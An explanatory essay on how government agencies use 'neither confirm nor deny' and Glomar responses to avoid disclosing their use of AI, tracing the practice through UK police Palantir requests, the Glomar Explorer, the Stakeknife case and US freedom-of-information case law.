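# Overseeing government AI use when agencies refuse to confirm or deny it

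## What does it mean to neither confirm nor deny, and who is kept from knowing?

To neither confirm nor deny (NCND) something is to give the same non-answer whether or not it is true. American and British officials have long used this reply to protect intelligence operations, informers and weapons, which leaves courts and legislatures to check activities that nobody in government will acknowledge. Military, intelligence and police bodies now give the same reply about artificial intelligence.

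On 26 March 2025 the Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI) answered a request about Palantir, an American company whose data-analysis products rely on AI. The requester wanted a list of contracts, the force's data-sharing and data-processing agreements with the company, and any privacy risk assessments. PSNI (2025) cited national security and law enforcement in replying that it could neither confirm nor deny holding any of this, and added that its decision "is not affected by whether we do or do not hold the information". Greater Manchester Police (2025) answered the same request on the same day in much the same words, and said it shared this position with other law enforcement agencies.

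Intelligence agencies do the same. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, refused to confirm or deny that it had records on its use of AI in intelligence gathering, according to the correspondence in MuckRock's *NSA for Records on the Use of AI Learning in Data Analysis*.

### Denial, withholding and "no comment"

Other British forces handled questions about Palantir differently. Police Scotland denied having a contract with the company. Leicestershire Police admitted holding documents but refused to release them. This is ordinary withholding, and the requester can still argue about what the documents contain. In January 2026 the Information Commissioner, who enforces the UK's Freedom of Information Act, let the force withhold most of the material but ordered it to release most of a contract (ICO, 2026). Under NCND the requester cannot make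 that kind of argument, because they do not know whether any documents exist.

In the ICO's *Chief Constable Surrey Police* (2025), the Commissioner rejected the force's refusal to confirm or deny whether it held information about Palantir. The force had to say whether it held any, but remained free to withhold the information itself. British police can still neither confirm nor deny in some cases. In the ICO's *National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC)* (2026), the Commissioner upheld that response to a question about another supplier, Dataminr.

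Denials are not rare, even in defence. UK Defence Journal's *UK government rules out Meta role in defence AI development* quotes a minister telling Parliament that the Ministry of Defence (MOD) does not use Meta's services to build national security AI. But when an agency denies one thing and refuses to answer about the next, the refusal can itself suggest an answer. Good Law Project's *UK police forces dodge questions on Palantir* reports that the Metropolitan Police told the campaign group the force had no contract with Palantir between November 2019 and July 2021, then would not say whether that was still true. Readers will infer that the force now has one, and the risk of such inferences is officials' main argument for refusing every time.

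An agency that gives an NCND reply under an information law makes a legal claim, unlike a press officer who says "no comment". The agency must name the exemption it relies on, and the requester can appeal. Newspapers once treated "no comment" and "neither confirm nor deny" as interchangeable. OGIS's *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide from the US office that mediates information disputes, cites a railway company that in 1911 would "neither confirm nor deny" reports about its plans.

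Ministers can also avoid a question without refusing to answer it. In May 2025 an MP asked whether the MOD had used AI to support routine operations. According to Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2025), the minister answered that AI support to such operations "is ambitious, safe and responsible". The wording implies that the support exists but gives no instance of it. Because the minister claimed no right to refuse, the MP had no refusal to challenge. UK Defence Journal's *MoD clarifies AI use in nuclear operations* reports a very similar answer about Britain's nuclear forces.

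### The Glomar Explorer

The practice is older than the US Freedom of Information Act. Langbart (2024), in *"Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Before the Glomar Explorer*, traces it to June 1878, when Secretary of State William Evarts told his staff not to give outsiders "affirmative or negative replies" about what the department had done, was doing or proposed to do.

Its American name comes from a ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) commissioned the ship to raise a Soviet submarine that had sunk in the Pacific in March 1968 while carrying nuclear missiles. The wreck lay about 16,500 feet down, and the cover story was that the billionaire Howard Hughes was mining the seabed. The 1974 attempt only partly succeeded. Burglars had by then stolen papers about the project from Hughes's office, and that autumn reporters began to hear rumours of it. The CIA's *The Exposing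 of Project AZORIAN* recounts that the agency's director, William Colby, personally asked journalists to hold the story. The Los Angeles Times published part of it on 7 February 1975, and the columnist Jack Anderson broke the rest on 18 March.

Three days later Harriet Phillippi, a Washington correspondent for Rolling Stone, wrote to the CIA. She did not ask about the submarine. She wanted the records of the agency's attempts to talk the press out of publishing. The CIA turned her down in April, and on 21 May it rejected her appeal with the statement that US government involvement "can neither be confirmed nor denied". (OGIS quotes a better-known version, in which the CIA adds that "hypothetically" any such information would be classified, and gives the 1976 court opinion as its source. Those words are not in the opinion.)

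Phillippi sued, and the trial judge ruled for the CIA after reading two sealed affidavits that her lawyers could not see. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit wrote in *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976) that it was as if she had asked to see a document reading either "yes, we have records" or "no, we do not". On this view, whether the records exist is itself information that an agency may have grounds to protect. The agency's refusal to answer also disrupts the usual procedure, in which a judge privately inspects the disputed documents, because the only papers to inspect are the agency's own explanations of its silence.

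The court accepted that a judge might have to read such explanations without the requester's lawyers present. But the CIA first had to justify its position publicly, in as much detail as possible, and let Phillippi test that justification. The court reversed the ruling and sent the case back. Many later summaries misstate what it decided. The ACLU of D.C.'s *Connell v. CIA*, for instance, cites the 1976 decision as holding that the CIA could refuse to confirm or deny. Phillippi had never disputed that an agency may sometimes refuse, and the judges decided only how an agency must defend a refusal.

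The government abandoned its refusal in May 1977, when the new Carter administration admitted that the CIA had run the project and had lobbied the press. It acknowledged 154 documents of the kind Phillippi wanted, released 16 in full and 134 with deletions, and withheld 4. She kept seeking the missing passages but lost in the D.C. Circuit in *Phillippi v. Cent. Intelligence Agency* (1981). Even after a requester defeats an NCND reply, the agency can still win the ordinary dispute over withholding.

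### Who invokes it, and before whom

In US freedom-of-information law, a refusal to say whether requested records exist is called a Glomar response. Any federal agency can give one, usually without searching its files. The requester can appeal within the agency and then sue, but according to OGIS, judges routinely accept the refusal if the agency explains logically or plausibly how an answer would harm national security. The requester's best reply is to show that the government has officially acknowledged the fact in a public statement specific enough that courts will no longer accept a refusal to confirm it. A leak does not count, and one agency's admission generally does not bind another. The practice has spread well beyond intelligence agencies, and is also used to protect personal privacy. In figures that RCFP, a press-freedom group, collected from federal agencies, the NSA gave the most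 Glomar responses, followed by the Air Force's investigators with 608, the US Marshals Service with 282 and the Department of Veterans Affairs with 202.

Under the state secrets privilege, the head of the US government department concerned can ask a judge to keep evidence out of a lawsuit because disclosing it would harm national security. If neither side can argue the case without that evidence, the judge can dismiss it. Many plaintiffs lose before that point because they lack standing, which requires a person suing in a US federal court to show a concrete injury of their own. Such an injury is hard to show when the government will not say whether it did anything to them.

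In Britain, "neither confirm nor deny" (NCND) is a general government policy that ministers, police and intelligence agencies apply in court, in Parliament and in answers to information requests. They usually use it when someone alleges that a named person is an informer, according to the UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of an application by the Secretary of State* (2025). In court, a minister signs a certificate claiming public interest immunity, the British rule for excluding sensitive evidence, and the judge or coroner decides the claim by weighing national security against open justice. The court may order a gist, which is a short summary of secret material for someone not allowed to see the original.

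Some British courts can also hold closed proceedings, in which the judge sees secret evidence that one party and its lawyers do not. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, represents the excluded party's interests. Coroners cannot hold closed proceedings, so an inquest cannot consider evidence covered by a successful immunity claim.

### Adversaries, the public and cleared overseers

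Officials justify the refusal by saying that an answer would help adversaries. Greater Manchester Police argued that criminals who learned which tool a force used could study its weaknesses, for example by finding a social media site that it did not search. But an information law offers no way to tell the public without also telling criminals, and PSNI treats every release as a disclosure to the world in general. The refusal therefore also keeps the answer from the public, including the journalists who ask and the people on whom the police may have used the tool.

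This reasoning does not apply to cleared overseers, who are the judges, inspectors, legislators and staff whom the state has authorised to see secret facts. An important example is the inspector general, who audits and investigates an agency from inside it or from an independent office. Inspectors general can be told whether a force uses Palantir without revealing anything to criminals. In Phillippi's case, the trial judge read affidavits that Phillippi never saw. Outsiders cannot tell from a public refusal whether overseers are checking thoroughly in private or not at all.

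A foreign government can also act on a secret before a requester gets official confirmation of it. By late June 1975, according to the CIA's *Project AZORIAN*, the Soviet Union had posted a ship to guard the wreck site, and the White House cancelled further recovery work. Phillippi waited almost two more years for the government to admit that the CIA had been involved.

### Secrets that nobody knows to ask about

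Clearance is of little use to an overseer who does not know there is something to ask about. The legal scholar David Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010) builds on a distinction between shallow and deep secrets that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew in 1988. A secret is shallow when outsiders know officials are keeping something from them, but not what it is. It is deep when a small group of similar officials hides its existence from the public and from other officials, so that nobody else can check or influence it.

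Pozen treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. In his example, a handful of CIA and White House officials plan to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If a few Justice Department lawyers hear of it, the number of people who know barely changes, but the lawyers may object and try to stop the plan because their job is to enforce the law. Timing also matters, because the public can't affect the plot if it only learns of it the day after the killing.

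Every NCND reply concerns a fairly shallow secret, since someone already knew enough to ask. The MOD, for instance, has refused to give any details of three Royal Air Force programmes involving AI. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* nonetheless names them (Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon), so an MP who reads it can question a minister about each. Nobody would ask about a fourth programme with no public name, so the MOD would not need to refuse. Unredacted's *What is Deep Secrecy* (2010) makes the same point about information requests. The point also applies to an inspector with every clearance if officials have never mentioned the programme to him.

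Pozen concedes that a secret's depth depends on how broadly one describes it. During the Second World War, everyone assumed that the US government was developing weapons, but hardly anyone could have guessed at an atomic bomb. Similarly, the public knows that armed forces use AI, but a particular use, such as ranking people as targets, could still be a deep secret.

### What can be hidden about AI

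An agency can conceal whether it has bought an AI system, whether it has deployed the system, whether it used the system in a given operation, and what the system contributed to that operation. Knowing one of these facts is not enough to infer the next.

Purchases leave the most traces, because contracts involve companies and public money. Hansard's *Ministry of Defence* (2026) records that the chair of the Commons Defence Committee questioned the MOD's dealings with Palantir in open debate in February 2026. The police forces that would not discuss their own dealings with Palantir were withholding the kind of information that the MOD had already been open about.

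Deployment is harder to see, particularly on a classified network, a government computer system cut off from the public internet, and it may not match announced policy. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* relays an Axios report, based on two unnamed sources, that the NSA was using Anthropic's model Mythos Preview while the Pentagon, to which the NSA belongs, was trying to block Anthropic as a supplier. Governments also apply NCND to deployments of other technology. In the ICO's *Secretary of State for Defence (Ministry of Defence)* (2026), the Commissioner let the MOD refuse to say whether it held information about an alleged deployment of anti-drone equipment at US air bases in Britain. Rules that make public bodies disclose their AI systems may not help if they contain a national security exemption for military or intelligence bodies.

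The fact at issue may be whether the government used AI in a particular operation. According to press reports, for example, US forces used an AI model in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Confirming this would not by itself reveal whether the model had summarised documents or helped to choose a target.

An AI system's contribution matters most when something goes wrong. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) describe a report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. It falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response. AI had played a part in the report. Lillis and Cohen learned this from unnamed sources, which American law does not treat as official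 acknowledgement, so their story alone would not stop an agency from refusing to confirm or deny that it has any record of the episode.

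## Why refuse even to deny, and when does the refusal protect anything?

The British government refuses to comment on false allegations as well as true ones, although it could deny the false ones. Its reasons come largely from Northern Ireland, where the Irish Republican Army (IRA), an armed group fighting British rule, killed people it suspected of informing.

In May 2003 newspapers identified Freddie Scappaticci as "Stakeknife", a secret informer working inside the IRA for the security forces. He denied it. His solicitor asked the security minister, Jane Kennedy, to say publicly that he was not Stakeknife, because the accusation could get him killed. Two days later her office replied that the government does not comment on intelligence matters.

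Scappaticci took the minister to court and lost. Carswell (2003), then Northern Ireland's most senior judge, accepted the reasons that a senior official, Sir Joseph Pilling, had given on oath (*In the Matter of an Application by Freddie Scappaticci for Judicial Review*). Confirming that someone is an agent puts that person in immediate danger, and denying it may endanger someone else under suspicion. Carswell gave most weight to the effect on later cases. Once ministers have cleared one person, their refusal to comment on another looks like confirmation. They could avoid this by denying every allegation, including the true ones, but then nobody would believe a denial. Agents who saw the government discussing such matters might also stop supplying information.

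The minister accepted that Scappaticci's life was at risk whether or not the story was true. Her lawyers argued that a denial would hardly help him, since the IRA made its own inquiries into suspected informers. Carswell thought this plausible but speculative, and relied more on the danger to other agents. Pilling had conceded that ministers could make an exception for an overriding reason. In December 2025, the UK Supreme Court still quoted Carswell's reasoning as the basis of the policy.

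### How much a refusal gives away

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that an agency uses a particular AI system. In 100 such cases, the agency would use the system in 30. If it refuses to answer in all 100, the observer learns nothing from a refusal, and the estimate stays at 30%.

Suppose the agency uses the system in 30 of 100 cases and refuses to confirm or deny it in all 30. If it truthfully denies use in 90% of the other 70 cases, it issues 63 denials and 7 refusals. Real use then accounts for 30 of the 37 refusals, so a refusal raises the observer's estimate that the agency is using the system from 30% to about 81%.

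The agency could hide its real uses better by lying. If it falsely denied half of them, a refusal would raise the observer's estimate of the chance that it was using the system to only 68%, but a denial would still leave a 19% chance that it was. If it denied real uses as often as it denied nonexistent ones, the observer would learn nothing from a denial.

| How the agency answers | Estimate after a refusal | Estimate after a denial |
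|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 30% | no denials |
| Truthfully denies 10% of non-uses | 32% | 0% |
| Truthfully denies 50% of non-uses | 46% | 0% |
| Truthfully denies 90% of non-uses | 81% | 0% |
| Denies 90% of non-uses and, falsely, 50% of uses | 68% | 19% |
| Denies 90% of non-uses and, falsely, 90% of uses | 30% | 30% |

One body's denial can also affect what people infer from another's refusal. Police Scotland revealed little about itself by denying that it had a contract with Palantir, but its denial makes the refusals from Northern Ireland and Manchester look more suspicious.

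The table also suggests that the government sometimes overstates its case. If an agency denies only 10% of non-uses, the estimate moves by two percentage points, so rare exceptions reveal little as long as observers believe they are rare. But everyone in Scappaticci's position has a reason to ask for an exception, and if ministers grant such requests often, each refusal becomes stronger evidence that the true answer is yes.

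Jon Boutcher, the chief constable of the PSNI, supports NCND and has used it many times in covert policing. But in a 2025 lecture published by the PSNI, he criticised a 2017 Cabinet Office guidance note. The note warned that being forced to depart from NCND even once would create a clear risk of serious harm to national security. Boutcher called this "manifestly wrong" and pointed out that the same note discusses exceptions. In his view, consistency means treating like cases alike, which does not always require the same answer.

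### Harmless facts that add up

Governments also refuse to release facts that would do no harm on their own, arguing that an adversary can combine several of them into a harmful one. American lawyers call this argument the mosaic theory. A contract notice might name a supplier, a job advertisement might mention the network its software runs on, and a budget line might show when the work began. Together, these could suggest which model a military headquarters is using.

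The D.C. Circuit's *Ryan Noah Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019) recounts how FBI director William Webster promoted the idea in 1982. Webster described an FBI test called Operation Mosaic and warned that requesters could uncover the bureau's sources and investigations by combining records released at different times or adding what they already knew. He quoted an earlier D.C. Circuit opinion that compared pieces of intelligence to pieces of a jigsaw puzzle.

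Pozen studied the mosaic theory as a law student, before his work on deep secrets. In an abstract reproduced in FreeGovInfo's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, he calls it "essentially valid" but says agencies have applied it in ways that nobody can disprove. An agency need only suggest that some unknown adversary might hold the missing pieces, and it could say that about almost any document. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, also finds the theory uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but notes that people usually offer it as an argument.

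In a 2005 WNYC Studios radio interview, *Sum of Its Parts*, Pozen discussed two court cases involving the mosaic theory. In *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, the government used the theory to justify closing a whole category of deportation hearings, and the court agreed without examining the risk in each one. In *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, a reporter wanted summary statistics on the FBI's use of search warrants that allow agents to delay telling the target. The government argued that adversaries could adapt if they knew how often agents used these warrants. The court examined that claim for itself, rejected it and ordered the release. At the time, this was the only freedom-of-information case in which a requester had defeated a mosaic argument.

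The interviewer objected that intelligence agencies know better than judges which facts an adversary could combine. Pozen agreed that courts should defer to plausible claims, but said they should reject unrealistic ones. An agency could help a judge tell the difference by explaining, in secret if necessary, which other facts it fears an adversary could use and what the adversary could work out from them.

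### From informers to surveillance

The case for uniform refusal is very strong when the secret is an informer's identity. Suppose ten people knew where the IRA had hidden some weapons, and one of them told the police. If the other nine ask the government whether they are suspected of being the informer and it truthfully clears them, it identifies the tenth. A mistaken inference can be just as deadly, and the danger may last for the rest of the person's life. MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, told Boutcher that a promise of permanent secrecy was crucial to its work with agents. He replied that nobody could honestly guarantee permanent secrecy.

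British judges have extended the reasoning to surveillance. Burton, a former president of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence services, described Carswell's judgment as relevant "by analogy" to interception. In 2025 the Supreme Court explained that targets who learn of a secret surveillance method may change their behaviour, so that the method stops producing intelligence. But exposing a method doesn't directly put a particular person at risk of being murdered, as exposing an informer can, and how much an agency loses depends on what the targets can do to avoid the method.

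### Facts that are already widely known

A refusal protects much less when people already know the answer. If observers are 99% sure that an agency uses a system, a truthful confirmation can raise their estimate by only one percentage point. In October 2026 an MP asked whether British diplomats had met August Hanning between 1998 and 2005, when he ran Germany's foreign intelligence service. It would be surprising if officials of two allied countries had never met in those years. In UK Parliament's *August Hanning* (2026), the minister answered that the government does not comment on intelligence matters.

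Scappaticci is now dead, and the media have called him Stakeknife for decades. Boutcher, who led Operation Kenova, the police investigation into Stakeknife, says that refusing to name the agent is "untenable and bordering on farce". He argues that the refusal prevents public scrutiny of the allegations' consequences, including the quashing of convictions for serious crimes and Scappaticci's resettlement in England at great public expense. In February 2026 a committee of MPs also called on the government to name Stakeknife, according to Irish Legal News' *Westminster committee calls for Stakeknife to be named*. That month the Northern Ireland Secretary, Hilary Benn, told the Commons that ministers were still considering it, according to Westminster Brief's *Troubles-era Violence*.

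Ministers reply that more than one man's secret is at stake. In Parallel Parliament's *Northern Ireland Troubles* (2025), Baroness Anderson tells the House of Lords that officially identifying any agent, living or dead, "calls into question the whole premise" of NCND. The Supreme Court made the related point that an informer in a dangerous foreign country might notice a disclosure in Belfast and wonder whether Britain would keep its promises. The informer could have that doubt even if everyone already knew the name disclosed.

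Boutcher cites past cases as evidence against this. Officials confirmed in criminal proceedings in the early 1990s that Brian Nelson had been an army agent, and in 2006 the Police Ombudsman said there was no evidence that Jean McConville, whom the IRA had murdered in 1972, had ever been one. He says neither statement harmed security. His evidence is useful but limited, because people who decide not to become informers rarely say so. The Supreme Court also considered the Secretary of State better placed than Boutcher to assess such risks, because the minister could consult all the agencies concerned.

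### Selective disclosure

Officials weaken their argument for consistently refusing to confirm or deny when they choose which secrets to reveal. Before the Iraq War, for example, the Bush administration declassified selected intelligence about Iraqi weapons. The public could not see even a heavily redacted version of the full assessment until the war was well under way.

Selective confirmation distorts an observer's estimate just as selective denial does. Suppose again that an agency is 30% likely to have used an AI system in an operation. If it confirms the half of its uses that went well and refuses to comment otherwise, a refusal lowers the estimate to 0.15/(0.15+0.70), or about 18%. The public would then underestimate AI's role in operations that went badly.

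Lawyers argued over selective disclosure in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *(1) Mr Vincent Kearney (2) British Broadcasting Corporation V (1) Chief Constable* (2025). MI5 had admitted unlawfully obtaining phone data about Kearney, a journalist, in 2006 and 2009, but would neither confirm nor deny any other monitoring of him or his BBC colleagues. Kearney's lawyers said that MI5 had already abandoned consistency and had not justified refusing to answer about the rest. MI5's lawyer answered that no absolute principle required uniform refusal, and that each case needed its own decision. A lawyer for Durham police added that consistency may matter less for communications data than for informers, especially when the data is many years old.

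MI5's position is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that any exception would endanger the whole policy. In an earlier case, *Beth v Security Service*, the tribunal had recorded the stricter view that NCND depends on absolute consistency. MI5 had not been consistent, since one of its officers had told a BBC journalist about an informer while the service assured courts that it had kept to NCND. ABC News covered the affair in *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026).

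### When the person asking has clearance

Officials can answer a cleared overseer in private. Boutcher says NCND should not apply to properly vetted investigators and oversight bodies. He also says Carswell received a secret briefing on Stakeknife's true identity before hearing Scappaticci's case. British law already requires the intelligence services to give the Investigatory Powers Tribunal whatever documents and information it needs.

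Officials can still worry about leaks, since every extra person who knows a secret might reveal it. This justifies limiting how many people have access and protecting the records they use, but it does not justify leaving an agency with no informed overseer. Boutcher reports that Operation Kenova found many cases in which officials had withheld vital intelligence from investigators out of habit and risk aversion rather than genuine security concerns.

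### What an adversary would learn about AI

An adversary would learn most from the name of a model. If the model is sold publicly, the adversary can buy access, look for inputs that mislead it, and try to infiltrate or hack the company that makes it. But agencies replace models much faster than an informer can change identity, so an old model's name may soon be worth little. The name is also worth less if the press has already reported it, although official confirmation would remove any remaining doubt.

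How much an adversary gains from knowing only the class of tool depends on what it can do in response. A militia that learns that analysts use AI to summarise documents can't do much with that. But if it learns that software looks for groups of phones that go silent together, its members can leave their phones switched on.

Pilling's point that denials can endanger other people also applies to AI use. Suppose a militia leader survives a raid and wants to know how soldiers found the hideout. If the government says it used no AI, the leader may suspect an informer instead. A truthful denial after one raid would also make a refusal to answer after the next one more revealing.

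Agencies can reply that even a general admission may reveal methods and suppliers. If only one company's language model runs on a classified network, confirming that analysts there used a language model identifies the company. The company might then face cyberattacks or protests, and other companies might hesitate to work with the government. Statistics can also reveal secrets about individuals. Lord Stevens investigated collusion between the security forces and paramilitaries. Boutcher recalls that Stevens told a parliamentary committee in 2011 that only 3 of the 210 people his team arrested were not agents. Anyone who knew that a person was among the 210 could infer that he was almost certainly an agent.

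But agencies can often choose a description broad enough to avoid this. Pozen recommends disclosing secret activities in general terms where specific details would be harmful, according to Unredacted. At the inquest into the 1997 murder of Sean Brown, the coroner published a summary stating that several people whom intelligence linked to the killing were state agents, without naming them. Boutcher says police have found no resulting harm to their operations or to the recruitment of agents. A military agency could similarly say that AI helped process intelligence for an operation, without naming the model, network or task.

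Boutcher would allow NCND only where officials can identify a specific harm that is real, serious and current, and where a lesser disclosure such as a gist would not reduce the risk enough. Greater Manchester Police's argument that criminals could study a tool's weaknesses might pass this test if someone asked which product the force used. The argument is much less convincing as a reason for refusing to say whether the force uses AI at all.

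## What can freedom-of-information requests reveal?

American courts require less of an agency than Boutcher would. An agency can refuse to say whether it has records if it gives a logical or plausible reason, and judges seldom examine that reason closely. Requests have still produced hundreds of pages about the Pentagon's AI contracts, but the Pentagon had already announced that those contracts existed.

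### From request to refusal

Suppose a journalist asks the CIA for records about its use of a particular language model. The Freedom of Information Act entitles her to them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified under a presidential order. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and for this the CIA usually relies on the National Security Act, which requires intelligence chiefs to protect "intelligence sources and methods".

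The NSA has its own, broader statute, passed in 1959, under which no law can force it to disclose its organisation, functions or activities. It doesn't have to show that an answer would do harm, because courts hold that Congress settled that question when it passed the statute.

An agency can give a Glomar response under either exemption, even if the fact it is protecting is not written down anywhere. In the D.C. Circuit's *Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. DOJ* (2025), a campaign group objected that officials had never marked the fact as classified, which the presidential order requires. The judges replied that the marking rule applies to documents, and here there was no document to mark. They also confirmed that an agency need not search its files before refusing to answer, so it may not have checked whether the records exist.

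If the journalist sues, the agency files a sworn statement from one of its officials. In *Connell v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2024), a typical case from the D.C. Circuit, CIA information officer Vanna Blaine swore that an answer could show adversaries the agency's "priorities, resources, capabilities, and relationships with other agencies". Judges give such statements "substantial weight". The court said the CIA could arguably have provided more detail, but ruled for it anyway. In Phillippi's case, 48 years earlier, the same court had told the CIA to justify its refusal publicly in as much detail as possible.

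Judges can also decline to look at secret evidence. In *Wilner v. NSA* (2009), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that judges need not read a classified statement if the government's public ones are sufficient. A judge can therefore uphold a refusal without learning whether the records exist.

### What counts as official acknowledgement

To show official acknowledgement, a requester must meet a three-part test, which the D.C. Circuit applied in *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990):

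1. The public information must match what the requester wants.
2. It must be as specific.
3. It must come from an official and documented disclosure.

In *Wolf v. CIA* (2007), the court adapted the official-acknowledgment rule to Glomar responses. The earlier disclosure must establish that the requested records exist, but it need not reveal their contents. Meeting this test can still gain a requester little. The CIA had to confirm only the records about Wolf's research subject that it had already officially acknowledged.

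To overcome an agency's refusal to confirm or deny, an earlier disclosure must also come from the agency itself, its parent department or the president. In *Frugone v. CIA* (1999), the court let the CIA refuse to confirm that it kept a certain person's employment records, even though the government's personnel office had already stated that it did.

A president's words may not be enough to make an agency answer either. In July 2017 President Trump tweeted that the Washington Post had "fabricated the facts on my ending massive, dangerous, and wasteful payments" to Syrian rebels. The journalist Jason Leopold and his employer, BuzzFeed, asked the CIA for its records on payments to these rebels. The trial judge thought it "wildly unlikely" that the agency had gathered nothing on the subject in eight and a half years of war, and ordered it to answer. The D.C. Circuit reversed that order in *Leopold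 v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2021). The judges wrote that Trump might have been confirming a programme or only complaining that the Post had made things up. He had not mentioned the CIA, and the court's precedents required certainty.

The Second Circuit had reached the same result about the same tweet seven months earlier, but its chief judge, Robert Katzmann, dissented. According to the Justice Department's *N.Y. Times v. CIA* (2020), he thought Trump's public statements could only be read as admitting that the payments existed. He added that the court had never treated every conceivable doubt, however implausible, as enough to defeat an acknowledgement. Katzmann's reading is more natural, since a president cannot end payments that nobody is making. But it doesn't fully answer the D.C. Circuit's other objection, that Trump never said which agency was involved.

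James Connell represented one of fourteen CIA prisoners whom the agency moved to the military base at Guantanamo Bay in September 2006. He had a clearer statement to rely on, but it came from a Senate committee rather than the CIA. The committee reported in 2014 that the prisoners had "remained under the operational control of the CIA" there. The CIA had commented on drafts of the report and helped decide which parts to declassify. When Connell asked for records of this control, the agency searched only a database of documents it had already released or reviewed for release. It found three, released two with deletions, and would neither confirm nor deny having any more.

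The court held that the Senate committee could not speak for the CIA. Connell also argued that the Senate report and evidence from military trials made it implausible that the CIA had no other records. The judges refused to consider such outside evidence, because doing so would be an "end-run" around the rule on official acknowledgement.

The Second Circuit is more flexible. In *Florez v. CIA* (2016), it treated FBI disclosures as relevant to whether a CIA refusal was justified, and told the trial judge to consider them. The ACLU of D.C.'s petition in *Connell v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2024) asked the Supreme Court to settle the disagreement. Under the D.C. Circuit's rule, even after a congressional committee has investigated a secret programme and had its findings declassified, the agency can keep refusing to tell anyone else whether it has records on the subject.

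### Acknowledged programmes, unacknowledged targets

A government that admits to a programme does not have to say whom it affected. In December 2005 President Bush acknowledged that the NSA had been intercepting international communications of people with suspected links to al-Qaeda. A month later, lawyers and law professors who represented Guantanamo prisoners asked whether the NSA had intercepted theirs. The NSA and the Justice Department would not confirm or deny it. The lawyers sued in 2007, after the government had announced that the programme was over. The government still argued, in the Justice Department's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, that the operational details were top secret.

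In this case, *Wilner*, the Second Circuit upheld the NSA's refusal because Bush had revealed the programme's existence but not its methods or targets. Extracts in Georgetown Law's *Wilner v. NSA* show that the judges called it "bad law and bad policy" to second-guess the intelligence agencies' predictions of harm. They found no evidence that the NSA was using the refusal to hide illegal activity. They did not rule on whether the programme itself was legal, which both sides agreed was a separate matter. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2010 (Mirdamadi, 2013, *Wilner v. National Security Agency*).

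The group that lost in the D.C. Circuit in July 2025 had asked a similar question about members of Congress. It named 48 current and former members of the intelligence committees and asked six agencies for records of two practices. One was collecting the members' communications as they crossed the internet's main cables. The other was "unmasking", in which officials ask for the name of an American left anonymous in an intelligence report. All six agencies gave Glomar responses.

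The NSA defended its response by arguing that clearing some of the people named would expose the others, and the D.C. Circuit accepted this argument. Because those people had served on the committees that oversee these agencies, the ruling also means that the public cannot use a freedom-of-information request to find out whether an agency has intercepted its overseers' communications.

The group argued that its request would also cover harmless policy documents, such as a general guide to unmasking members of Congress. The judges answered that the group had asked only about named people between particular dates, and that the agencies were entitled to read the request as written. A separate request for the general rules might have been more successful, because an agency can admit to having a policy without revealing whom it has applied it to.

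### What the drone case won

The best-known defeat of a Glomar response came in the D.C. Circuit's *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2013). In January 2010, the ACLU had asked the CIA for records about the use of drones to kill particular people. The CIA replied that any answer would reveal whether it operated drones or at least had an "intelligence interest" in drone strikes.

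By the time the appeal judges ruled, three senior officials had discussed the strikes in public. President Obama had defended them in an online question session. His counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, had confirmed them in a speech and described how officials used intelligence when deciding whether to strike. Leon Panetta, as CIA director, had told an audience that strikes in Pakistan were "very precise" and caused little collateral damage.

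None of the three had said that the CIA flew drones or held documents about them. But the judges could not believe that Panetta had reached his view without seeing a single document. They declined to endorse "a fiction of deniability that no reasonable person would regard as plausible".

The ACLU benefited from asking about drones operated by anyone in the US government, because the CIA could admit to having records without admitting that it flew drones itself. The judges did not decide whether the agency could refuse to answer narrower questions.

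The case then became an ordinary dispute over withholding. The agency normally has to list the documents it withholds, with a reason for each, in a Vaughn index. The judges accepted that, in unusual circumstances, an agency might admit to having records but decline to count or describe them.

Back in the trial court, the CIA acknowledged 12 legal memoranda and thousands of documents. Courthouse News' *ACLU Loses Bid for CIA's Charts on Drone Strikes* reports that Judge Rosemary Collyer let it withhold everything except a redacted version of one white paper. The ACLU had sought the targets, dates, locations and death tolls of strikes. Collyer agreed with the government that such details could reveal the programme's scope, successes and limitations. In a parallel case in New York, according to Justia's *ACLU v. US DOJ* (2016), the appeal court let the government withhold all 52 documents that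 the ACLU was still seeking, and seven more that a lower court had ordered it to release.

### British requests

The UK's Freedom of Information Act gives people a right to be told whether a public body holds some information, and a separate right to receive it. A body that gives a "neither confirm nor deny" (NCND) reply claims an exemption from the first right. Section 23(5) applies where confirming or denying would disclose information from or about the security bodies listed in the Act. Section 24(2) applies where refusing to confirm or deny is reasonably necessary to safeguard national security, and section 31(3) where confirming or denying would be likely to hinder law enforcement.

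Under sections 24 and 31 of the British Freedom of Information Act, a public body that refuses to confirm or deny holding information must show that the public interest in refusing outweighs the public interest in answering. American judges do not weigh the public interest under Exemptions 1 and 3 of the US Act. But the CIA and the NSA must at least reply to requests, while the British Act does not cover MI5, MI6 or GCHQ.

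A recent case shows how little the balancing can achieve when the subject is covert technology. Atole Enaholo asked the Home Office when it had authorised the police to use microwave sensors that can detect people through walls, whether every force had them, and what policy governed them. The Home Office would not confirm or deny holding any of this information. Its barrister told the tribunal that it would always give that answer about covert technology, "no matter how fanciful".

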